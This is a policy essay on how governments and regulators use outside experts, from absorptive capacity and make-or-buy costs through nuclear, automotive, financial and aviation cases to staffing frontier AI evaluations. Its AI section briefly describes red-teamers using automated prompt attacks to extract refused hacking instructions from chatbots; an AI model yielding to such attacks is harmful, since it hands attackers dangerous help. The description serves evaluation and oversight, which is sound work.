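The business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained this in general terms in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, understand it and use it. They argued that it depends mostly on the related knowledge an organisation already has. A company without chemists can buy a chemist's report, but it will struggle to tell whether the findings are new, correct and relevant to its products.

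Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company's research and development produces discoveries and also helps the company understand other people's. A company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may find it hard to start again, because new ideas build on those it missed. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that hiring consultants could quickly fix this, because some of the missing knowledge concerns the company's own products and ways of working. Nuclear safety bodies apply a similar idea when they require an organisation to be an informed customer for the work it buys.

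Absorptive capacity, an organization's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, helps explain why outside experts can both depend on in-house staff and replace them. An agency with no engineers can't use an engineering report properly. Its first few engineers make such reports much more useful, but once it has 50, they can write most of the reports themselves. The value of outside advice might therefore rise at first as an agency hires specialists and then fall, except in narrow fields where the agency still has no specialists.

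The opposite worry is "hollowing out", in which buying expertise erodes the knowledge an organisation needs to use it. An agency might give contractors its most difficult technical work and leave its own engineers to manage the contracts. The engineers get out of practice, and the best leave for the firms that now do the interesting work. The agency then writes vaguer specifications, misses more mistakes and eventually needs outside help to decide what expertise to buy. The Dutch roads agency's loss of design skills, which McKinsey blamed on leaving so much work to the market, fits this account.

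American state highway departments lost about 40,000 employees between 1997 and 2020, a fall of roughly 20 per cent. *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow, 2026) reports that governments have outsourced more and more civil engineering. Officials and builders told the researchers that departments used more consultants because good engineers had retired or left, so in this case the loss of staff came first. An agency should buy less advice if buying it drives staff away, but if it buys advice because staff have already gone, cutting the consultants without recruiting anyone would leave the work undone.

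Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the share of managers at English hospital trusts that spent more on consultants. They concluded that consultancy does not hollow out management, but their data are too imprecise to support this. Their central estimate is that a trust with 2.7 times the consultancy spending has a share of managers 0.9 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Managers make up only 2.2 per cent of employees, so the data are compatible with both severe hollowing out and none. A trust could also keep the same number of managers while losing the ones who know how to judge a consultant's work.

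### A make-or-buy calculation

Whether an employee or a contractor is cheaper depends on how much work the agency needs. Suppose a specialist on staff costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, close to the California average of $154,000 for a project head, and a contractor charges $1,500 a day. If supervising the contractor takes staff time worth another $300 a day, each contractor day costs $1,800. The employee is then cheaper if the agency needs more than about 83 days of work a year ($150,000 ÷ $1,800).

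The table compares the average yearly cost for different workloads, assuming that one employee can do 200 days of specialist work a year.

| Work needed | Employees only | Contractors only | One employee, with contractors for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days every year | $150,000 | $72,000 | $150,000 |
| 100 days every year | $150,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 |
| 260 days every year | $300,000 | $468,000 | $258,000 |
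| 300 days every third year, none in between | $300,000 | $180,000 | $210,000 |

An agency with a steady 260 days of work should employ one specialist and hire contractors for the other 60 days. The work in the last row averages 100 days a year, which is above the 83-day threshold, but contractors are still cheapest because an employee would have nothing to do in two years out of three.

The threshold also depends on the cost of supervision. If supervising a contractor costs only $100 a day, the threshold rises to about 94 days. At $600 a day, which might be realistic for an unfamiliar task with a vague specification, it falls to about 71 days.

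The daily rates are open to dispute, mainly because people disagree about overheads such as offices and administration. *NYU Study On Contracting Out Engineering Services* (2023), which a trade body for consulting engineers hosts on its website, puts the full cost of a state engineer at $272,684 a year, compared with $217,020 at a private firm. The study's overhead rates imply direct pay of about $87,000 in both cases, so overheads account for the whole difference. But an agency that already has an office and a payroll department doesn't need new ones for each engineer it hires. *TED TESTIMONY to the Joint Budget Committee*, from the New York public employees' union PEF, cites reports that consultants cost 65 to 87 per cent more than comparable state employees. The trade body and the union both have an obvious interest in the answer.

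The example also assumes that the agency has someone who can supervise the contractor. Without a specialist, the agency may spend very little on supervision because nobody knows what to check, and the contractor will look cheaper than it is. A mistake that adds 3 per cent to a $5 million contract costs $150,000, as much as the specialist's annual salary. An agency that needs only 40 days of work might still want to employ a specialist, who could do some of it and check the rest. In quiet periods, the specialist could train colleagues or prepare for the next project.

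On the other hand, a contractor who has done the same job for ten clients may do it better than an employee who has done it once. If its needs change, the agency can also end a contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee.

Finally, the agency may not be able to hire anyone good for $150,000. Senior engineers in the private sector earn $210,000 to $380,000, according to figures Liscow and colleagues use for California. At $300,000 a year, the threshold in the example doubles to about 167 days. Government pay rules may not allow such a salary, in which case the agency has to use contractors even if an employee would be cheaper. Liscow and colleagues calculate that California would lower its total costs by paying private-sector wages to keep its experienced engineers.

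## How do regulators in other industries use outside experts?

Regulators of nuclear plants, cars, banks and aircraft have all brought in outside experts, on very different terms, to help judge products or businesses that belong to someone else. The company under review holds most of the information and may contest the findings. By contrast, a government that hires advisers for a hospital or a road is the buyer and can refuse a bad deal.

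| Case | Who selected the experts | Who paid | Who directed the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support for nuclear regulators | The regulator or the government | Public funds, or the industry through fees | Usually the regulator |
| NASA's study of Toyota cars, 2010–11 | The US road safety agency | The US government | The agency set the question and NASA ran its own analysis |
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | Usually the firm, with the regulator's approval | The firm | The regulator sets the scope |
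| US foreclosure review, 2011–13 | The banks, with the regulators' approval | The banks | The consultants, under contracts with the banks and guidance from the regulators |
| US aircraft certification | The manufacturer, from its own employees | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's managers, under the aviation regulator's supervision |

### Nuclear safety and the informed customer

Nuclear safety has the most detailed written rules on outside experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety standards that many countries use in their own regulations. Its *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013) gives a dozen reasons for seeking outside advice. Some involve gaps in the staff's expertise, such as having no geologist when a company proposes a new site. Others also apply to well-staffed regulators, such as a reactor design unlike any they have licensed, a short-term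 increase in work, or a calculation that needs an independent check. In 2018 the IAEA replaced this guide with a broader one, which also mentions the need for a second opinion.

Both guides advise the regulator to be an "intelligent customer", or informed customer. Its staff should know enough to spot a problem, decide whether it needs outside help, supervise the experts, and understand and evaluate their work. The guides only recommend this, but a higher-ranking IAEA standard requires regulators to employ enough qualified staff.

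A nuclear regulator might pay an engineering firm to simulate whether a reactor's emergency pumps would keep the core cool after a pipe breaks. An informed customer would specify which pipe breaks and how large the hole is. Partway through, its engineer might ask why the simulation assumes that both pumps start. If the core stays cool only when both do, the engineer will know that the result depends on a doubtful assumption. A regulator without such an engineer would learn only that the core stayed below the temperature limit.

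The IAEA also says that a regulator's officials should not pressure experts to give a convenient answer, and should record how they dealt with differences of professional opinion. The experts must not tell a plant's operator anything that could be mistaken for an order from the regulator, and a representative of the regulator should normally supervise their contacts with the operator.

Conflicts of interest are harder to handle in a small field. In its 2013 guide, the IAEA accepted that a regulator may find no expert free of all potential conflicts, because the few people who understand a problem may already work with the industry. The regulator should then watch the work closely and check the advice for bias. A large firm can also use separate units for its regulator and industry work, but the regulator then has to verify that the separation is real.

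A firm's reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. In governments' comments on the draft guide, collected by the IAEA (2011), Britain pointed out that competence often belongs to individuals and that a contract shouldn't bind the regulator to a firm after those individuals leave. The recorded response was to expand the section on competence.

These guides are good evidence of what experienced regulators consider sensible, but they don't measure whether it works. Two of the six people who drafted and reviewed the 2013 guide also had some stake in the subject, because they came from organisations that give technical advice, one French and one Italian.

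The Fukushima accident of 2011 is better evidence of what can happen when a regulator is not an informed customer. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission concluded that the regulators had less expertise than the power company they supervised, and that the company had used this to influence the rules. More outside advice might not have helped, because the regulators would still have had to recognise which questions the company was avoiding.

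### Permanent technical support organisations

Many nuclear regulators rely on a technical support organisation, a permanent body of scientists and engineers that helps with licensing, inspections and research. The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018) distinguishes between those inside the regulator, as in the United States and Canada, and separate bodies, as in Belgium and South Korea. A separate body may be public or commercial, and may have public or private funding.

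An internal organisation is easier to use because the regulator needs no tender or contract and the scientists already know its procedures. But they face no competition, so the regulator has to make sure their knowledge stays current. A separate body with its own research programme can keep specialists busy between licensing cases and move them when the workload rises. According to the IAEA, maintaining these research capabilities costs more but helps to retain expertise. This addresses one problem with consultants hired for occasional work, whom nobody pays to stay expert between jobs.

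Governments have changed their minds about which arrangement is better. Japan moved its separate support organisation into its new nuclear regulator in 2014. France had one of the best-known separate institutes, but merged it with the regulator in January 2025 because the government expected quicker decisions. Many of the institute's staff objected that the merger would weaken the separation between the experts, who had published their own opinions, and the officials who decided how to respond to those opinions.

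Britain's nuclear regulator chooses its own outside experts, but the industry pays for them. When the regulator assesses a new reactor design, it hires technical contractors for some of the work, supervises them and makes the final judgement itself. It then recovers its costs from the company seeking approval. The contractors don't need to please that company to get paid, though some may hope to work for it later.

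### NASA and Toyota's electronic throttles

Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Some drivers and safety campaigners suspected the electronics were also at fault. In these cars, sensors measured how far the driver had pressed the pedal, and a computer opened the engine's throttle. A fault in the sensors or software might therefore make a car speed up by itself.

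The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, had many engineers but few who could investigate this. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House committee investigating the recalls, said at a hearing in February 2010 that NHTSA officials had reported having no electrical or software engineers on staff. NHTSA began a study that spring, which Work Truck says Congress requested, and asked NASA for help. NASA had specialists in computer-controlled systems, electromagnetic interference and software reliability, and it had no commercial interest in car sales.

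NASA's engineers studied the electronic circuits and analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software, looking for any fault that could open the throttle wide without the car's computer detecting and recording an error. In Michigan, other specialists exposed cars to strong electromagnetic radiation to see whether it could interfere with the controls. NHTSA's own staff tested cars in Ohio, looked for further mechanical causes and checked whether the faults under study could occur on real roads, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Outside reviewers also examined the test plan, and NHTSA published their review in a supplement to its report.

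The work took ten months, according to Quality Digest's *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011). NASA found no evidence that an electronic fault had caused a large unintended acceleration. Its engineers did find that two particular faults in the pedal sensors could, in theory, cause one by together imitating a driver pressing the pedal. But if such pairs of faults were occurring on the road, single faults should have been more common than pairs and shown up in warranty records, which contained little sign of them. Sticking and trapped pedals remained the only known causes.

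NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) was more cautious than the headlines about it. NASA wrote that no reasonable amount of testing could prove that electronics as complex as those it examined had no errors, so failing to find a fault did not show that the system had none.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for lawyers suing carmakers, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions. The firm had an interest in reopening the question, but its complaint was reasonable. The agencies removed much of the software analysis from the published version to protect Toyota's commercial secrets, so other engineers could not repeat the analysis.

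Some of NASA's information may also have been wrong. In a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a fatal crash, Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified that NASA had believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors. Barr said that the crashed car, a 2005 Camry, had no such protection, and described software faults that could make the driver lose control of the throttle. The crash victims' lawyers had hired Barr, and the jury's verdict against Toyota doesn't settle the technical dispute. Still, his testimony illustrates how much even a capable and independent expert relies on what the company discloses.

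NHTSA's lack of specialists also left it unable to answer public concerns about car electronics convincingly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later reviewed the investigations, including the study NHTSA had commissioned from NASA. They thought NHTSA had been justified in closing its inquiry, but found its inability to answer these concerns troubling. They recommended a standing panel of technical advisers. NASA had helped with one investigation, but NHTSA would face similar questions as cars came to contain more software.

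### Skilled persons in British finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, can order an outside review of a firm under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The reviewer, known as a "skilled person", is usually an accounting or consulting firm. The FCA might order a review if it suspects that a bank's checks for money laundering don't work.

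The FCA can appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so. If the firm appoints the reviewer, it proposes a candidate, the FCA approves or rejects them, and the firm signs the contract. If the FCA appoints the reviewer, it uses a panel of pre-approved suppliers and considers their skills, staff, price and conflicts of interest, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. In either case, the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays.

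Firms appointed the reviewer in 26 of the 31 reviews that the FCA ordered in the year to March 2026. Twelve of them covered financial crime, and eight covered controls and risk management. Only 11 reviewers did all the work. The FCA ordered another eight reviews between April and June 2026 and appointed none of the reviewers itself.

The FCA reports that the 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Costs varied widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts the total for three insurance reviews at about £625,000, or roughly £208,000 each, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million.

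Under this arrangement, the regulator gets specialists without paying for them or running a tender, and a firm can't easily complain about a reviewer it proposed itself. But the reviewer has mixed incentives, because the FCA may refuse to approve it next time if its reports are too gentle, and the next bank may nominate a competitor if they are harsh. The FCA limits this problem by controlling the scope of the review, which prevents the firm from leaving out awkward questions, but the reviewer still has a good deal of discretion in how it answers them.

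Reviewers sometimes criticise the firms that select and pay them. It is hard to know how often they are too lenient, because the FCA keeps most of their reports confidential.

One of the few public reports concerns the Royal Bank of Scotland. In 2014 the FCA ordered a review of how the bank had treated small businesses in financial difficulty, and the consultancy Promontory found that inappropriate treatment was widespread. The FCA published only a summary, but a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. Later that year the FCA announced that, despite Promontory's findings, it could not discipline the bank, largely because most commercial lending was outside its powers.

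### The American foreclosure review

American bank regulators tried a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. In 2010, reports emerged that staff at mortgage companies were signing foreclosure documents without checking them. In April 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and a third regulator issued orders against 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and begin foreclosures. Most were banks or parts of banks. Each servicer had to hire an independent consultant to find customers harmed by the servicer's mistakes in 2009 and 2010, and the servicer then had to compensate them.

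About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The regulators wanted the consultants to find as many harmed borrowers as possible and to treat similar cases alike at all 14 servicers. By December 2012 the consultants had more than 800,000 loans to review. A single file could require them to check fees, payment records, bankruptcy protection and state foreclosure law.

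GAO found that the regulators had given the consultants guidance that was too broad and had kept changing it, which caused delays. They had also left the consultants to choose important features of their samples. This affected how many files a consultant reviewed. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95 per cent confidence, a consultant needs a random sample of roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

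To estimate an error rate to within three percentage points, a consultant who expects errors in 5 per cent of files needs to review about 203 files. A consultant who makes no assumption, and uses the most cautious value of 50 per cent, needs about 1,067. If both find errors in 20 per cent of their files, the larger sample is accurate to within about 2.4 points, but the smaller one only to within 5.5. The consultant with the smaller sample should then review more files, but whether they do depends on the rules for extending the sample, which could also differ between consultants.

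A regulator can cope with such differences if it notices them early. GAO found that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had no objective measures for detecting them and didn't compare the consultants' methods. They therefore couldn't tell whether a consultant reported few errors because the bank had made few or because the consultant had missed them. Borrowers were also kept waiting for information, and those who requested a review as soon as applications opened heard nothing for almost a year.

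In January 2013 the regulators ended the review at 11 of the 14 servicers and replaced it with a settlement. American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews* puts the settlement at $9.3 billion, which includes two servicers whose orders came later. About $3.6 billion of this was cash for some 4.2 million borrowers, an average of around $860 each. The banks had paid the consultants about $2 billion, according to figures discussed at a Senate hearing that April. By 2014 the regulators had ended the reviews at all but one of the 16 servicers eventually covered, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014).

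The new agreements paid borrowers without establishing whether each had been harmed. The regulators defended this as a faster and cheaper way to compensate people, and by then it probably was. But HousingWire reports that a GAO official told senators nobody had calculated exactly how many homeowners the banks had harmed, which made it hard to judge whether $9.3 billion was too much or too little.

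Critics in Congress blamed the practice of letting banks choose and pay the consultants. This gave consultants a reason to be lenient, but also a reason to keep working, since they billed by the hour and had a very large number of files to review. GAO emphasized planning and monitoring more. Its explanation fits the evidence better, because British firms also choose and pay most of their reviewers, and the FCA's system has lasted much longer. If the US regulators had hired the consultants themselves but written the same guidance, they would probably have had many of the same problems.

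### Boeing and delegation to the regulated firm

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must confirm that a new aircraft design meets thousands of safety requirements. It has long let some of the manufacturer's employees do part of this work. Since 2009, employees at large manufacturers have done it in units whose members the company selects and manages. A Boeing engineer in such a unit can examine a part Boeing designed and confirm on the FAA's behalf that it meets the rules.

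This is delegation to the regulated firm, which differs from hiring an outside expert in two ways. A Boeing engineer depends on Boeing for salary and promotion, while an outside expert doesn't work for the company under review. The engineer in Boeing's unit also makes official findings, while an outside expert normally gives advice that the regulator may reject. The IAEA doesn't want a nuclear regulator's advisers to make even a casual remark that an operator could mistake for an official demand.

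The FAA delegates because manufacturers know their aircraft in the most detail and because it would need far more staff to do everything itself. In March 2019, its acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. By then, Boeing had around 1,500 people in its unit, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

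An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing had described MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, but later let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The transportation department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about this change but that important certification engineers did not. By late 2016 the FAA had handed back to Boeing 79 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules.

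Staff of the House transportation committee's Democratic majority reached harsher conclusions in September 2020. They reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Of the authorised employees who responded to a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent said they felt undue pressure.

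An advisory committee appointed by the transportation department was much less critical. In January 2020 it concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was effective and worth keeping. Its strongest argument was that flying had become extremely safe during the decades in which the FAA delegated this work. However, a good overall record doesn't show that the FAA could recognise when it needed to examine a particular design itself. That requires engineers who understand the design well enough to know which parts not to delegate.

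More FAA staff would not have solved everything. The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who serves in these units and barred companies from interfering with their work. The FAA still delegates checks to companies. It took back the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, but let Boeing resume some of them in September 2025.

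### What separates the better cases from the worse

The strongest pattern in these cases is that regulators struggled to oversee outside work when they knew too little about the subject themselves. The FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to see that it deserved close examination, and the American bank regulators couldn't compare consultants' methods. NHTSA is a partial exception, because it got a useful study from NASA despite having few specialists in the field. NHTSA could still test cars, search complaints and warranty records, and check whether NASA's theoretical faults occurred on the road. It was less able to judge the software analysis, which remains in dispute.

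Experts also do better with a limited question. NASA had to find out whether one system could cause one kind of failure. A skilled person usually examines a few problems at one firm. The foreclosure consultants, by contrast, had to make consistent legal and financial judgements about hundreds of thousands of loans at 14 companies, under rules that changed while they worked. A pilot study of a few hundred files might have exposed the differences between the consultants' methods before the banks spent much money.

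Who controls the work seems to matter more than who pays for it, though payment gets much of the attention, including in arguments about evaluators hired by AI companies. British reactor designers pay for experts whom the regulator selects and supervises. Financial firms pay for reviews whose scope the FCA sets. Boeing's arrangement was riskier because the company employed the people doing the checks, managed their careers and controlled much of what the FAA learned.

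None of this helps if the company withholds information or provides wrong information. Boeing did not pass on its simulator result, and NASA may have misunderstood Toyota's memory chips. A regulator can reduce this risk by using its legal powers to demand original records and by letting experts test the product themselves. Publishing the methods would also let others find mistakes, but the companies' secrecy claims limited publication in the Toyota and foreclosure cases.

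Five cases can't establish how much each condition matters. Disasters and scandals lead to public inquiries, while competent reviews often stay confidential, so the record probably makes outside help look worse than it is. The cases also differ in several ways at once. The foreclosure review was much larger than any skilled person review, took place in another country and followed a financial crisis, so comparing them can't show how much poor guidance mattered. A comparison of nine audit regimes by Stein and colleagues covers more industries, but it too relies on selected cases.

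The need for regulators to be informed customers has the strongest support, because failures in aviation, banking and nuclear safety all involved regulators who couldn't properly check what others told them. Road costs were also higher in American states that had too few engineers to supervise their consultants. The case for regulators selecting every expert is weaker. It would remove an obvious source of bias, but the FCA has relied mostly on reviewers chosen by the firms under review, and too few of the reviewers' reports are public to tell how much bias there has been.

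## Do the reasons for hiring advisers apply to assessing frontier AI?

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors hire outside experts for much the same reasons as a city planning a public-private partnership. They want specialist skills they seldom need, extra help when work piles up, current knowledge, and a second opinion that others will trust. Whether these are good reasons for hiring experts to assess frontier AI depends on what an assessment involves and who can do each part.

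### Assessing one risk, step by step

Suppose the regulator in the Northgate example also wants to know whether N5 could help a criminal with little training shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Security specialists begin by modelling the threat. They describe who might try this, break the attack into stages and look for the stage at which unskilled attackers usually fail. If N5 helps only with the stages that unskilled attackers already manage, it adds little danger.

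The regulator then sets a threshold, the result that would make it act. It might decide to intervene if N5 lets a novice carry out an intrusion within a week that would normally require a professional. It should set the threshold before testing starts, because officials who already know the score may choose one that avoids a dispute with the company.

Next, engineers build tests on practice networks with no connection to the internet. Many use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends checking whether these exercises measure real attacking ability or only puzzle-solving, and how difficult they are. A very easy test gives no useful warning, and a model may fail a very hard one even though it could already break into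 a poorly defended hospital network.

For elicitation, engineers give N5 the tools an attacker would have, let it take notes and retry, and adjust their instructions until its results stop improving. They also need to know how people perform with and without N5. Suppose 60 volunteers with basic computing skills attempt the practice attack, half with N5 and half with only a search engine. If 12 of the 30 with N5 succeed and 5 of the other 30 do, N5 seems to add 23 percentage points to the success rate. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 45, so N5 might make almost no difference or a very large one.

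The engineers have so far used a version of N5 without safeguards. A red team now tries to get the same help from the public version. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them dangerous instructions it had at first refused to give. The institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A safeguard that delays a skilled team for six hours may stop most casual criminals, but probably not an organised gang.

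Finally, someone has to interpret the results. The test can overstate the danger of N5 if the practice network has no security staff watching for intruders, or understate it if the volunteers give up sooner than a criminal would. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

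| Step | Main skill | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model the threat | Knowing how real attackers work and where they fail | Intelligence agencies, police, firms that investigate break-ins |
| Set a threshold | Risk analysis, and authority to decide for the public | Government officials, with advice from specialists |
| Build tests | Security engineering and test design | Security firms, universities, government testing institutes |
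| Elicit full ability | Practical experience with large AI models | AI companies, testing institutes, a few non-profits |
| Compare with people | Experimental design and statistics | Universities and research firms |
| Test safeguards | Finding ways round refusals and filters | Testing institutes, security firms, independent researchers |
| Interpret the result | Several of these skills at once | Usually a mixed team |

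An assessment of biological risks would need virologists instead of security specialists, but it would need the same kind of AI engineers and statisticians. A public body that assesses several risks will therefore use its AI engineers all year and each group of subject specialists only occasionally.

### How limited access produces wrong results

Even a very good team can reach the wrong conclusion if it can't examine the model properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model itself, information about it and time to test it. Too little of any of these can lead testers to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overestimate one (a false positive).

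Testers can easily miss an ability that shows up only occasionally. Suppose N5 completes the practice attack in 2 per cent of attempts, and the company's usage limits allow the testers 30 attempts. The chance that all 30 fail is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. With 300 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 0.2 per cent. As a rule of thumb, testers who see *n* failures and no successes can rule out only success rates above roughly 3/*n*, which is 10 per cent after 30 attempts and 1 per cent after 300. A patient criminal could try thousands of times, and so might succeed even at a rate too low for the testers to rule out.

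Deeper access makes each attempt more informative. With grey-box access, testers may be able to see the probability the model gave to each possible next word. They can then estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. They may also be able to train the model further on similar tasks, which can bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed. White-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in openly available models that ordinary questioning missed. But Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on companies' closed models.

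The test might give a false positive if the engineers accidentally left a password in the practice network, or if N5's training data included a published solution. To detect either problem, testers need some information about the training data and enough time to read the records and repeat the test. A team that has to report after four days may conclude that N5 has a skill it lacks.

The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers sometimes get much less. Britain's AI Security Institute and another outside evaluator had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the company's Astra model but got four, NPR reports. Deeper access can partly compensate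 for a short deadline because testers need fewer attempts, but extra documents don't help if nobody has time to read them.

Charnock and colleagues reviewed other research and companies' published practices. They did not measure how often limited access leads to a wrong finding, so the size of the problem is unknown. But the reasoning applies equally to civil servants and contractors. If a regulator's results are poor because it had only four days and black-box access, it should use its legal powers to get more time and deeper access before it pays anyone else to work under the same limits.

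A government testing institute can't do that. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release. Hiring more experts would not have given the institute access to Anthropic's model.

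### The argument from public-private partnerships

The argument for using outside experts to assess frontier AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable public bodies hire outsiders for tasks that are rare, complex or irregular.
2. Assessing frontier AI is a task of this kind.
3. Public bodies that assess frontier AI therefore need outsiders too.

The evidence from PPPs and nuclear safety supports the claim that capable bodies hire outsiders. It is much weaker evidence that they get better results by doing so, and the premises do not establish that they "need" outsiders. At most, common practice creates a presumption that hiring outsiders is sensible, and that presumption is only as good as the reasons for the practice.

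Assessing frontier AI is clearly complex, but it is less clear that the skills are scarce in a way that contractors can fix, or that the work is occasional, as it is for a city that builds a hospital once a decade.

### Rare skills and public pay

AI companies pay far more than governments. The EU AI Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn a million dollars or more, according to Transformer. In December 2025, the American centre offered $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Britain's AI Security Institute offered £65,000 to £145,000, or roughly $87,000 to $193,000, in *Misuse Red Team*, a job notice from September 2026.

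The British institute can offer that much because it adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top of the range, the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the salary. Governments can therefore partly control how scarce specialists are on their own staff, even if they can't match what AI companies pay.

The AI Office can also hire only EU citizens and takes months to do it, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Britain's AI Security Institute can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. Transformer reports that the institute had about 90 technical staff by August 2025, including senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and that at least two AI Office employees had moved there that year. In October 2026 the institute listed only eight openings, about half of them general invitations to express interest, so it doesn't seem to have many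 unfilled posts.

The AI Office has found it harder to hire as planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and hoped to add 35 by the end of the year. That November it planned to hire another 53, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. But in August 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS that attributes the slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales.

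The Office's AI safety unit was about the same size in October 2026 as in June, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). It had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article from tportal that draws on Politico. The official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

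In the United States, CAISI's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* invokes a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Another, for a specialist in CAISI's evaluations of biological AI models, uses the same wording. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

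Some of the American centre's troubles have little to do with a shortage of experts. Its budget was $10 million a year for three years, while the sponsor of a bill to give the centre a legal footing thought it would need closer to $100 million a year. Its leadership has also been unstable, which contractors can't make up for. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the centre hired and fired a director within days in April 2026 and lost the next one after a few months.

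Contractors also recruit from the same small group of people. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel argues that almost all of the necessary expertise is inside the companies that governments want to regulate. Hiring a firm gives a government access to an AI engineer it couldn't afford to employ on its own pay scale, but it doesn't increase the number of AI engineers. This may still be worth doing, though the government pays the firm's profit margin and the engineer's experience stays with the firm.

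The PPP argument works better for subject specialists. There are plenty of virologists and hospital security engineers, but most don't want to become full-time AI testers. A regulator may also need each for only a few weeks a year, so it would make little sense to keep them all on staff.

### Uneven workload

AI companies decide when to release their models, so testers can't plan their year. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Several employees of the British institute went on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which relays a Financial Times report. Causes of burnout included a tight schedule of tests before release and worries about the technology.

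Suppose five companies each release four important models a year, and each assessment takes six people ten working days. That adds up to 1,200 days of work a year, about what six full-time employees can do. But if three models arrive in the same fortnight, the institute needs 18 people at once.

A city that employed a PPP lawyer between projects would be paying for idle time. An institute with 18 testers would have about 2,400 days of staff time a year left after its assessments, but the testers would also need to build harder tests, reassess models that companies had updated, and study new ways round safeguards. Assessing frontier AI is more like continuous work with sudden peaks, which favours a larger permanent staff than the PPP comparison suggests.

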